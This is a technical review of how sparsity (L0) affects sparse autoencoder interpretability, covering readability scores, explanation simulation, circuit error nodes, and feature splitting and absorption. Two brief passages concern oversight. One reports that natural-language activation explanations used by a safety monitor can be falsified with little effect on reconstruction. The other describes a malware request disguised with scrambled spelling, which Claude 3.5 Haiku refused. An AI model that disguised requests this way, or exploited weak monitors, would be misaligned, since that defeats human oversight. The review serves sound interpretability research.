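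They also object to averaging over all latents equally, because a few latents account for much of the activity. They define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation strength at a token, averaged over tokens. They applied the ranking test to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 dictionaries. The judge ordered all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Allowing longer descriptions raised accuracy slightly but did not eliminate the difference.

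The difference is small, and its size depends heavily on which language models write and judge the descriptions. On six dictionaries, it ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points across four combinations of models. It was not statistically significant for JumpReLU dictionaries or for Gated ones, which choose the active latents separately from estimating their strengths. Zhang and Wang think the high L0 of those dictionaries may explain this.

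Results for larger models are mixed. The dominant quarter scored lower in 75% of the dictionaries tested for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three sizes of Qwen3. It would score lower in about half by chance, so the Qwen3 results do not support a general rule.

The evidence for duplication is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if the directions they add to the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

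Such duplicates can each have a clear and different description. In a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M with an L0 of 80, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test text, but only seven times together, so a score based on where they fire would treat them as two readable features. Yet their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the score of "aim" as the next word by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. A reader who saw only one of the latents would think its effect was specific to "the" or to possessives.

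Lowering L0 does not obviously help with either problem. In 17 of 18 groups of GPT-2 small dictionaries with the same design and width, activity was more concentrated in the top latents when L0 was lower, but another family of dictionaries showed no such trend. Pairs that looked like sharding also occurred in dictionaries with an L0 below 50.

### How the scores change with L0

The early evidence favoured low L0. In 2024, Gao and colleagues described latents in GPT-2 small with n-grams, which are short token patterns that can include wildcards. They took up to 16 texts on which a latent fired and cut each to the shortest ending that still activated the latent at half strength or more. They then tested which of the remaining tokens they could replace without stopping the latent from firing, and measured recall on another 16 texts. Apart from the very dense dictionary described above, latents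 were easiest to describe in wide dictionaries with a low L0.

However, n-grams capture only very simple patterns. A latent for a broad topic would do badly on this test even if a person understood it immediately, so the result may only mean that a low L0 produces more latents tied to particular words. Gao and colleagues also found a benefit of higher L0. They removed latents one at a time and measured how widely the model's predictions changed. Latents from dictionaries with a higher L0 had narrower effects, until the trend reversed at an L0 of 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the activations.

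Detection scores show the same trend as the n-gram results. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With both methods, dictionaries with an L0 of 128 tended to score lower than those with an L0 of 32.

Balagansky and colleagues also trained a single dictionary to reconstruct activations well at every L0 up to 128, and its score was almost the same at 128 as at 32. The ordinary dictionaries therefore seem to score lower at least partly because of how they were trained, not just because more latents are active. The comparison covers one layer of one model, and Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that human raters need to check it.

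Karvonen and colleagues tested seven training methods over a much wider range of L0 values, from 20 to about 1,000. They concluded that a lower L0 often helps readability. They also report that Bricken and colleagues and the 2024 paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs found the most interpretable latents at L0 values between 20 and 200.

Zhang and Wang analysed 246 dictionaries from this suite and found a correlation of −0.66 between automated interpretability and loss recovered, and −0.88 among the dictionaries with about 4,000 latents. Loss recovered rises with L0, so much of this correlation probably reflects lower interpretability scores at high L0. But a correlation over such a wide range does not show whether an L0 of 50 is better than 100.

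The ranking test gives a much weaker result. Zhang and Wang sorted dictionaries into 88 groups, each sharing a training method and width, and correlated L0 with the ranking score within each group. A higher L0 went with a lower score in 53 groups and with a higher score in 35. Only 3.4% of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. Many groups contained only three or six dictionaries, so the test could easily have missed a moderate trend.

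Still, the disagreement with detection scores suggests that part of the apparent advantage of a low L0 may come from the detection test itself. The ranking test draws its texts from each latent's own activation range, so narrow latents gain little from easy random texts. The automated scores that McDougall and colleagues reported for Gemma Scope 2 also changed little with L0.

Sensitivity moves slightly in the opposite direction. Tian and colleagues compared 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries with L0 values from about 20 to 200. At a fixed width, latents in dictionaries with a higher L0 fired more reliably on matching text. Width mattered more, with average sensitivity between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Both trends remained after they controlled for how often each latent fired.

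There is fairly good evidence that latents become harder to describe when L0 rises from the tens to many hundreds. The evidence for a difference between about 30 and 150 is weak, because the studies disagree and narrow latents more easily get high scores on the measure that most favours a low L0. Readability alone is therefore little reason to choose an L0 of 50 over 100, and 100 will usually preserve more of the model's behaviour.

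## How much behaviour survives when only explained features are kept

A dictionary can score well on both readability and faithfulness and still explain little of what the model does. Suppose 90% of its latents have accurate descriptions, but the other 10% account for most of the reconstruction of activations. The average readability score will be high and the added loss low, yet someone relying on the descriptions will miss most of the model's behaviour. A combined test removes whatever the descriptions don't cover and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains.

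### Simulating latents from their explanations

Gao and colleagues built such a test in 2024 by replacing the real strength of each latent with a prediction:

1. Write an explanation for every latent. They used the n-gram patterns described earlier, which are cheap to run on every token.
2. At each token, use only the explanation to predict a strength s for the latent.
3. Multiply the predictions for each latent by c = E[sa]/E[s²], where a is the real strength and E is an average over a set of training tokens. This constant minimises the squared difference between predicted and real strengths.
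4. Multiply each latent's direction by its predicted strength and add the results to get a reconstruction.
5. Put this reconstruction into the language model and measure the loss.

The earlier "stop" example shows how the test handles bad explanations. Suppose the latent fires at strength 5 on the four texts with "don't stop" or "can't stop" and doesn't fire on the other 16. An explanation predicts 1 where its pattern appears and 0 elsewhere.

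| Explanation | c | Squared error in strength |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 100 |
| "stop" | 2 | 60 |
| "don't stop" | 5 | 50 |
| "don't stop" or "can't stop" | 5 | 0 |

The explanation "stop" had perfect accuracy in the 14-text detection test. In this test, its false alarms lower c to 2, so the latent is too weak where it should fire and is also active where it shouldn't be. Latents that the model depends on more also count for more in this test, because wrong predictions about them do more damage.

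On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the simulated latents preserved more of the model's performance than an explanation based only on bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). Wider dictionaries with a lower L0 gave a lower loss in this simulation, although a higher L0 normally gives a lower loss when the real activations are used. The extra latents in the denser dictionaries therefore helped only when their real activations were available, because their explanations were too poor to replace those activations.

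This is some of the best evidence for a low L0, but like the earlier n-gram results, it may only reflect how well n-grams suit latents tied to particular words.

### The same test with English descriptions

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, repeated the test with descriptions written by a language model. They mainly used a transcoder for the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input.

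Llama 3 8B read each description with a text and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the latent should fire on the last token. Paulo and Belrose then adjusted each latent's predictions to match the distribution of its real strengths, and kept the 32 largest.

With real strengths, the transcoder raised the model's loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. With every latent simulated, the loss matched a checkpoint trained on 10–15%, about the same as setting the MLP output to zero. Without the adjustment, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results, although even with real strengths the loss matched a checkpoint trained on about 10% of the data.

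The descriptions failed mainly because they predicted too much activity. Even if the descriptions correctly predicted silence 99% of the time, a dictionary of this size would have about 320 false firings per token, compared with 32 real ones. The measured figure was around 80%, which implies more than 6,000 false firings per token. The adjustment removed many of these but also silenced latents that should have fired.

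Descriptions in this dictionary would have to predict silence correctly 99.9% of the time for false firings to be no more common than real ones. In a dictionary with a million latents and an L0 of 100, they would need to be correct 99.99% of the time. A detection test with ten random texts cannot distinguish 99% from 99.9%, so a dictionary can have excellent detection scores and still produce more false firings than real ones. The requirement also becomes stricter as a dictionary gets wider or sparser, which works against the advantage that Gao and colleagues found.

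The experiment probably understates what descriptions can do. Llama 3 8B is a weak simulator by current standards, and Paulo and Belrose calibrated its predictions on only 10,000 prompts, because each prompt required a separate prediction for each of the 32,768 latents. With idealised calibration, the rewritten model did outperform one with the MLP output set to zero.

### Rebuilding activations from free text

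A newer method replaces the dictionary with a text bottleneck, so there is no L0 to choose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction, and the resulting autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

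However, a description can help reconstruct an activation without being true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in such descriptions against the text that produced the activation. In the four models that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Lek and colleagues also trained three autoencoders of their own, and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Their check may count some true claims as unsupported, since a description can be right about something in the model's processing that does not appear in the text.

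*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related problem. A model standing in for a safety monitor scored the correct description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But falsifying one claim in a description changed the reconstruction about as little as mechanically swapping one word.

A combined score is therefore less trustworthy when the explanations were trained to optimise it. The n-grams and English descriptions in the dictionary tests came from examples of where each latent fires and were not rewarded for lowering the model's loss, so they are less prone to this problem.

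### Counting the bits in an explanation

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treated a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender has to state which latents are active and how strongly. Identifying one latent among D takes log₂ D bits, and stating its strength takes B bits, so the description length per token is at most about

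L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 uses about 65 active latents per activation. If each strength is stored in 7 bits and identifying each active latent takes 14.6 bits, the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best dictionary is the one with the shortest description among those whose error is below a chosen tolerance.

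Comparing two values of L0 properly requires two dictionaries with nearly the same error. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 can supply them:

| L0 | Width | Predicted error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2^24 (about 17 million) | 0.299 | 32 × (7 + 24) = 992 |
| 64 | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 0.297 | 64 × (7 + 21) = 1,792 |
| 32 | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 0.339 | 32 × (7 + 21) = 896 |

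The first two rows are a fair comparison, and the sparser dictionary needs 45% fewer bits despite being eight times wider. The third row has the shortest description but a larger error, so the principle cannot be used to rank it against the others. Without a limit on the error, the best dictionary would have no active latents and need no bits.

The main practical objection is that a user has to train many dictionaries to the same error before comparing them, and a different error tolerance may change which one ranks best. Even the GPT-2 comparison does not meet this requirement, because the dictionary explained 93% of the variance while the raw coordinates lose almost nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair.

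The simple bound also does little to discourage very wide, very sparse dictionaries. Halving L0 shortens the description unless the bits per active latent more than double. Starting from the second row of the table, they would more than double only if the dictionary had over 2^49 latents. The bound leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, which are spread over the whole dataset and become negligible when it is large.

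Ayonrinde and colleagues found that dictionaries with an intermediate L0 gave the shortest description in a small experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained the dictionaries to the same error and calculated description length in bits from the observed distribution of each latent's strengths. Dictionaries with a low L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits, and those with a high L0 learned small fragments. Those with an intermediate L0 learned latents that resembled pen strokes, which many digits share.

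They did not run this sweep on a language model, so it is unclear whether the same would happen in one. A short description can also be unreadable, because an incomprehensible latent takes as many bits to send as a clear one with the same firing pattern. They therefore also require that a person can understand each latent separately and add their meanings together.

### Circuits built from latents

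Another way to combine the two tests is to pick a specific behaviour and find how few latents can produce it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to give "have" a higher probability than "has".

They trained dictionaries on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. To keep the model's behaviour unchanged, they wrote each activation as the reconstruction plus its error, x = x̂ + ε, and treated both the latents and the errors as nodes in a graph. They estimated how much each node affected the choice of verb, and the nodes whose estimated effect was above a threshold form the circuit.

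To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured m, the model's preference for one verb form over the other:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node set to its average. If m is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 2.4 for C, the faithfulness of C is 2.2/2.8, or 79%. Completeness is measured as the faithfulness of everything else once the circuit is removed. The ideal score is 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task if the circuit is complete.

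Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few latents eliminated the performance even with all the error nodes left in place, so the error nodes alone were not enough for the task.

But the latents could not do it alone either. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed, and adding more latents to the circuit could not restore it. Removing the errors for the MLP and attention outputs did less harm. The quality of the dictionaries suggests why:

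| Position | L0 across layers | Added loss per dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 127–215 | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 5–160 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 54–108 | 0.24–0.58 |

These losses come from inserting one dictionary at a time. A circuit without error nodes uses all the dictionaries at once, so their errors accumulate. *RelP* (2025) finds the important nodes with a different method and reports the same pattern when it removes the error nodes.

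Counting nodes also makes circuits of latents look smaller than they are, because one error node stands for a vector of 512 numbers, while one neuron is a single number. The comparison also depends on what counts as a neuron, and Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of an activation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares several kinds of units on the same benchmark, including MLP neurons, and concludes that circuits of neurons can be small too.

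The circuits that people read explain much less of the model's behaviour than the main result suggests. For a case study of agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. That circuit's faithfulness was 21%, even with error nodes included. The latents were also only moderately readable. Human raters gave the ones most important to this task an average score of 62 out of 100, compared with 53 for random latents and 33 for random neurons.

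*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still adds the reconstruction error back at each layer, using dictionaries with an L0 as close as possible to 100.

### Replacement models and error nodes

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured how much the errors contribute in larger models at Anthropic. They built what they call a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for all the MLPs in a model and leaving the attention layers unchanged. Each transcoder latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

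The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, an average L0 of 88 and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7% even at an L0 of 235.

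A local replacement model, built to study a particular prompt, adds the missing error back at every layer and token and freezes the attention patterns. These corrections make its output match the original model's exactly, however poor the transcoder, so the 50% figure is the better guide to what the latents can do alone.

Ameisen and colleagues draw graphs from the local model that show the added errors as error nodes. These nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs, so causes can't be traced back past them. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through latents, rather than ending at error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error.

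For one example prompt, the graph had a completeness of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes. The replacement score is lower because errors can enter at every step. If 80% of the influence at each step comes from explained nodes, only 64% remains explained after two steps and 41% after four. Separate transcoders for each layer, which produce longer chains, had almost the same completeness on this prompt (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37.

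People then prune the graph to make it readable, which removes more of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for another prompt, counting the removed nodes as errors:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning leaves most active latents out of the final graph, so raising L0 to shrink the error nodes need not add many nodes to read. Neither Marks and colleagues nor Ameisen and colleagues tested this by varying L0 alone.

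A graph with few error nodes may still describe the wrong mechanism, because the transcoder might produce the right outputs in a different way from the original MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change to both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

Engels and colleagues showed that dictionary outputs at earlier layers partly predict the errors at later layers. A graph could therefore, in principle, trace some of the influence of error nodes back to latents.

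For now, the errors can dominate on prompts that matter to an auditor. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Anyone using a circuit as evidence should report its faithfulness both with and without the error nodes.

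## How sparsity splits and absorbs general features

A dictionary may contain readable latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) use this example to explain feature splitting in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, and point out that the missing general category may be the one that matters for the model's behaviour. The gap would not show up in the added loss or an automated interpretability score, because the narrow latents can reconstruct the activations well and each is easy to describe.

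### Why splitting lowers the loss

Suppose a model represents each punctuation mark as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. All marks share the "punctuation" direction, and each also has a direction of its own. Three possible dictionaries would then handle a comma as follows:

| Dictionary | Total latents | Active at a comma | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "punctuation" only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
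| "punctuation" and a separate latent for each of the three marks | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| one combined latent per mark, such as "punctuation + comma" | 3 | 1 | 0 |

As with the earlier "Canada" latent, training favours the combined latents over the more informative set of four. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that the narrower latents barely overlap, because several would fire on the same input if they overlapped heavily, which would raise L0.

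Combining features can also take many more latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. Using one latent for each combination reduces the number active to one but requires nine latents in total. With ten colours and ten shapes, the same reduction would take 100 latents instead of 20. Pressure for a low L0 therefore favours combining features, and a large width makes enough latents available to do so. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the features are independent.

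### Separating width from L0

Researchers first described splitting by comparing dictionaries of different widths. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a wider dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the same sparsity penalty. L0 hardly changed across most of them, which isolates the effect of width:

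| Width | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The average latent fires on about one token in 72 at a width of 3,072 but only about one in 2,240 at the largest width, so the latents become much more specific.

L0 also has its own effect on splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) counted how many latents it took to detect the first letter of a word in Gemma Scope dictionaries, and found that splitting was more common at a lower L0. One dictionary, for example, had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues don't regard this as a problem in itself, because a reader can easily find both latents and may want the distinction.

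### Latents made of other latents

If wider dictionaries only split features more finely, widening them might eventually produce a complete list of basic features. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from wider dictionaries into narrower ones and measuring the change in error.

Some latents reduced the error, so they carried information that the narrower dictionary lacked. Most of them had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent already there. By that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary half as wide, including one that fired on "make sure".

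The wider dictionary's other latents mostly repeated what the narrower dictionary already contained. Replacing the narrower dictionary's latents with these counterparts lowered L0 on average, because the wider dictionary represents the same information more sparsely. Some of the wider dictionary's latents resembled several latents in the narrower one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

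Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check these decompositions, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's entries and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

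The evidence that these latents are composite is good, but the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance of their directions. Its entries are not a final list of features either, because it is also a sparse dictionary with a chosen width and L0, and training for sparsity could combine features in it too. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several widths for each task. They studied only two fairly small models and no very wide dictionaries.

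The "Einstein" latent also hints at a more serious problem, feature absorption, because it already supplies the direction for "starts with E".

### Why absorption lowers L0

Chanin and colleagues named absorption and showed why training favours it. In a simple example, the direction s represents "starts with S", the direction h represents the word "short", and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation is s + h on "short" and s on other words that start with S.

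An honest dictionary has one latent that adds s and fires on every S word, and another that adds h and fires on "short". An absorbing dictionary changes the "short" latent so that it adds s + h, and the S latent stays silent on "short":

| Word | Share of tokens | Active latents, honest | Active latents, absorbing | Error in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | p | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| other S words | q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
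| all other words | 1 − p − q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These latents contribute 2p + q to L0 in the honest dictionary and p + q in the absorbing one, so absorption lowers L0 by p, the rate at which the specific latent fires. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, a general feature was active on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. Here p is 0.05 and q is 0.20, so absorption lowers the two latents' contribution from 0.30 to 0.25. The trained SAE learned the absorbing solution, but when the features were independent, it recovered them all correctly.

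In real text, "short" might make up one token in 10,000, so absorbing it would lower L0 by only 0.0001. But reconstruction doesn't get any worse, so no part of the loss offsets even this small reduction. Absorption lowers L0 in the same way for other S words that have their own latents. If all their latents absorb the S direction, the general latent never fires and the feature has split completely.

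Training can also reach absorption gradually. Let δ run from 0 (honest) to 1 (full absorption). The S latent reads the activation along s − δh, and the "short" latent adds h + δs. On "short", the S latent then fires at strength 1 − δ and the "short" latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (h + δs) = s + h

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. The average L1 penalty is λ[p(2 − δ) + q], which falls steadily as δ increases, but the number of active latents drops only when δ reaches 1.

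TopK methods have no sparsity penalty, but they still reward absorption because it frees a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues showed this with a BatchTopK dictionary limited to an average of two active latents. Their data had 12 features, of which 2.14 were active on average. The dictionary learned to absorb one feature into another, which reduced the average number of latents needed to 1.90, below the limit. *C²R* (2026) proves for a pair of latents that L1 penalties and TopK both favour splitting and absorption when the reconstruction is equally good.

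Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature, its latent could still fire weakly when the specific feature was present. It fired at 0.22 when the general feature's strength was 1.00, at 0.12 when it was 0.90, and not at all when it was 0.75. Without the specific feature, it fired at 1.00. A milder form of absorption appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require the general feature to be present every time the specific one is.

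### Absorption in trained dictionaries

Finding absorption in a real model requires a concept whose correct answers are known, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the raw activation. They then compared the probes with latents from every Gemma Scope dictionary for the residual stream with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and found that no dictionary's latents matched the probes.

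One dictionary for layer 3, with an L0 of 59, had a clear "starts with S" latent that did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Chanin and colleagues then removed the S direction from the latent and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the latent's S component, which the latent's label doesn't mention. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this intervention covers only one latent in one dictionary.

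Chanin and colleagues looked for similar cases across hundreds of dictionaries:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the most useful one, and add another whenever it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This prevents ordinary splitting from counting as absorption.
2. Collect words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
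3. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including a smaller set trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B with L1 and TopK methods. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in dictionaries that were wider or had a lower L0. It also varied widely between letters, so a result for one letter is weak evidence about another.

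The rate is probably an underestimate because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will write the answer, so removing a latent at the original word no longer has much effect, even if absorption is present.

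### The SAEBench absorption score

Karvonen and colleagues adapted this test so that it works at every layer and includes partial absorption. They replaced the removal experiment with a measure of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. Write M for the total contribution of the main latents and A for that of the absorbing latents:

absorption score = A / (A + M)

Suppose the activation at an S word has a component of 10 along the probe's direction. If the main latent supplies 2 and other latents supply 6, the score is 6/8, or 75%. If the main latent supplies all 10, the score is 0. The final score is the average over every word the probe classifies correctly. If a tenth of the words score 75% and the rest score 0, the average is 7.5%. Karvonen and colleagues report one minus this average, here 92.5%, so higher values in their charts mean less absorption.

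With the settings used for the absorption score, any other active latent with a positive component along the probe's direction can count as absorbing. The score therefore includes absorption spread over many latents, but it can also include overlap unrelated to absorption. This makes it better for comparing dictionaries than for estimating how many words a latent misses.

Across one set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, absorption fell as L0 rose. Absorption increased with width for every training method, although only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which train dictionaries of several widths inside one another. Among Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to a million latents, wider ones also had more absorption. The patterns were substantially different in Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents spelling less reliably. The evidence that a higher L0 reduces absorption therefore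 comes mainly from one family of models and one kind of concept, spelling.

### Which failures come from the objective

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a theoretical paper from 2026, gives reasons to doubt that better training would remedy splitting and absorption. It analyses what the sparse-reconstruction objective favours across the whole distribution of activations, leaving out the effects of limited data and imperfect optimisation. In this analysis, the value of a direction depends on how much of the unexplained activation projects onto it above a sparsity threshold.

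Merging several features into one latent, or splitting one feature among several, can follow from this objective directly. Absorption arises in sequence, because each direction already selected changes what is left to explain. The "short" example illustrates how the order could matter:

- If a latent for s is selected first, it explains the S direction on every S word. Only h is left on "short", so the next latent can represent "short" alone.
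- If a latent for s + h is selected first and fires only on "short", it explains the whole activation there. The S direction is left only on other words, so the next latent learns "starts with S, except short".

Different random starting points can therefore produce different dictionaries. Martin-Linares and Ling also note that learned features vary between training runs and levels of sparsity. A latent that appears in only one run may still be useful, but it is weak evidence that the model represents the concept as a unit.

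The paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering when the feature is active. In full absorption, the S latent has exactly the right direction but fires on the wrong set of words, while the "short" latent fires on exactly the right words but has the wrong direction. Checking only one of these properties would therefore mean approving one of the two flawed latents. The two kinds of recovery coincide only under special conditions, for example when a single feature dominates the cases in which a latent fires.

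*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes a protocol for training 3,300 SAEs on synthetic nested features, with different amounts of nesting, sparsity penalties and widths. According to the paper, trained SAEs don't necessarily reach the global optimum, where theory predicts merging. The theory is therefore better evidence that good optimisation won't prevent these failures than evidence of how often they occur.

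### Why a readable label can hide absorption

Martin-Linares and Ling describe a latent for numbers that stops firing on dates and percentages once these have their own latents. It might still fire on prices, counts and measurements. The label "numbers" would describe all of these examples correctly, and nothing in them would show that dates are missing. The label "short" is misleading in a different way, because it leaves out the S direction that the latent also supplies.

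Good reconstruction does not reveal absorption either, because the absorbing latent compensates for the one that fails to fire. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) note in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that an overall fidelity score can be 0.99 even when 5% of latents behave incorrectly, if the others compensate.

A few spot checks can easily miss absorption. If a latent fires on 95% of S words, it has a 60% chance of firing on all of ten randomly chosen ones. With 100 different words, the chance falls to 0.6%. Testing the same word in 100 sentences is much less useful, because absorption tends to affect particular words.

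A more reliable check starts with labelled examples of the concept, including as many of its subtypes as possible. The practitioner trains a linear probe on the raw activations and finds the latent, or small group of latents, that best matches it. For each example where the probe detects the concept but these latents are inactive or unusually weak, the practitioner calculates how much every other active latent contributes along the probe's direction. If a "date" latent repeatedly contributes the missing "number" direction, it has probably absorbed the "number" feature. The practitioner can test whether the model uses that direction by removing it from the "date" latent and measuring the change in the model's answer.

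Without labelled examples, the weights can still show signs of absorption. In the derivation above, the general latent's encoder contains a negative component of the specific feature, while the specific latent's decoder contains a positive component of the general one. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry to find candidates, but warn that it may have other causes, so a practitioner would still need to check the candidates on text.

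### What a higher L0 changes

If a general feature always has the same strength, as in the idealized "short" example, absorption removes an active latent without adding reconstruction error. Raising L0 then shouldn't help, because absorption lowers the loss however small the sparsity penalty is. In real activations, the feature's strength can vary. Suppose the S direction, s, has an average strength of m on "short", with variance v, and the penalty is λ per active latent. Separate latents for S and "short" can reproduce the varying strength exactly. A single absorbing latent can add only a fixed amount of s for a given strength of h, and the best amount, m, leaves an average squared error of v.

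The loss on "short" is then 2λ for the non-absorbing latents and λ + v for the absorbing one, so absorption gives a lower loss when v is less than λ. With v = 0.04 and λ = 0.10, the loss is 0.20 for the non-absorbing latents and 0.14 for the absorbing latent. Lowering λ to 0.03, which raises L0, changes these losses to 0.06 and 0.07, so the non-absorbing latents now have the lower loss. If v were zero, the absorbing latent would have the lower loss at any positive λ.

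This simple model fits the finding that a higher L0 reduces absorption without eliminating it. It also suggests that absorption will persist most where the general feature has nearly the same strength every time the specific one occurs. Spelling may be such a case, because "short" starts with S in every sentence. *HiPACE* (2026) takes a related approach and derives a boundary, based on the number of active latents, that predicts transitions in synthetic data.

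In Gemma Scope, first-letter latents from dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher recall but lower precision. Latents for S, for example, missed fewer S words but fired on more words that start with other letters. Average F1 scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 also depended on the letter. For rare letters such as Z, the best L0 was the lowest available.

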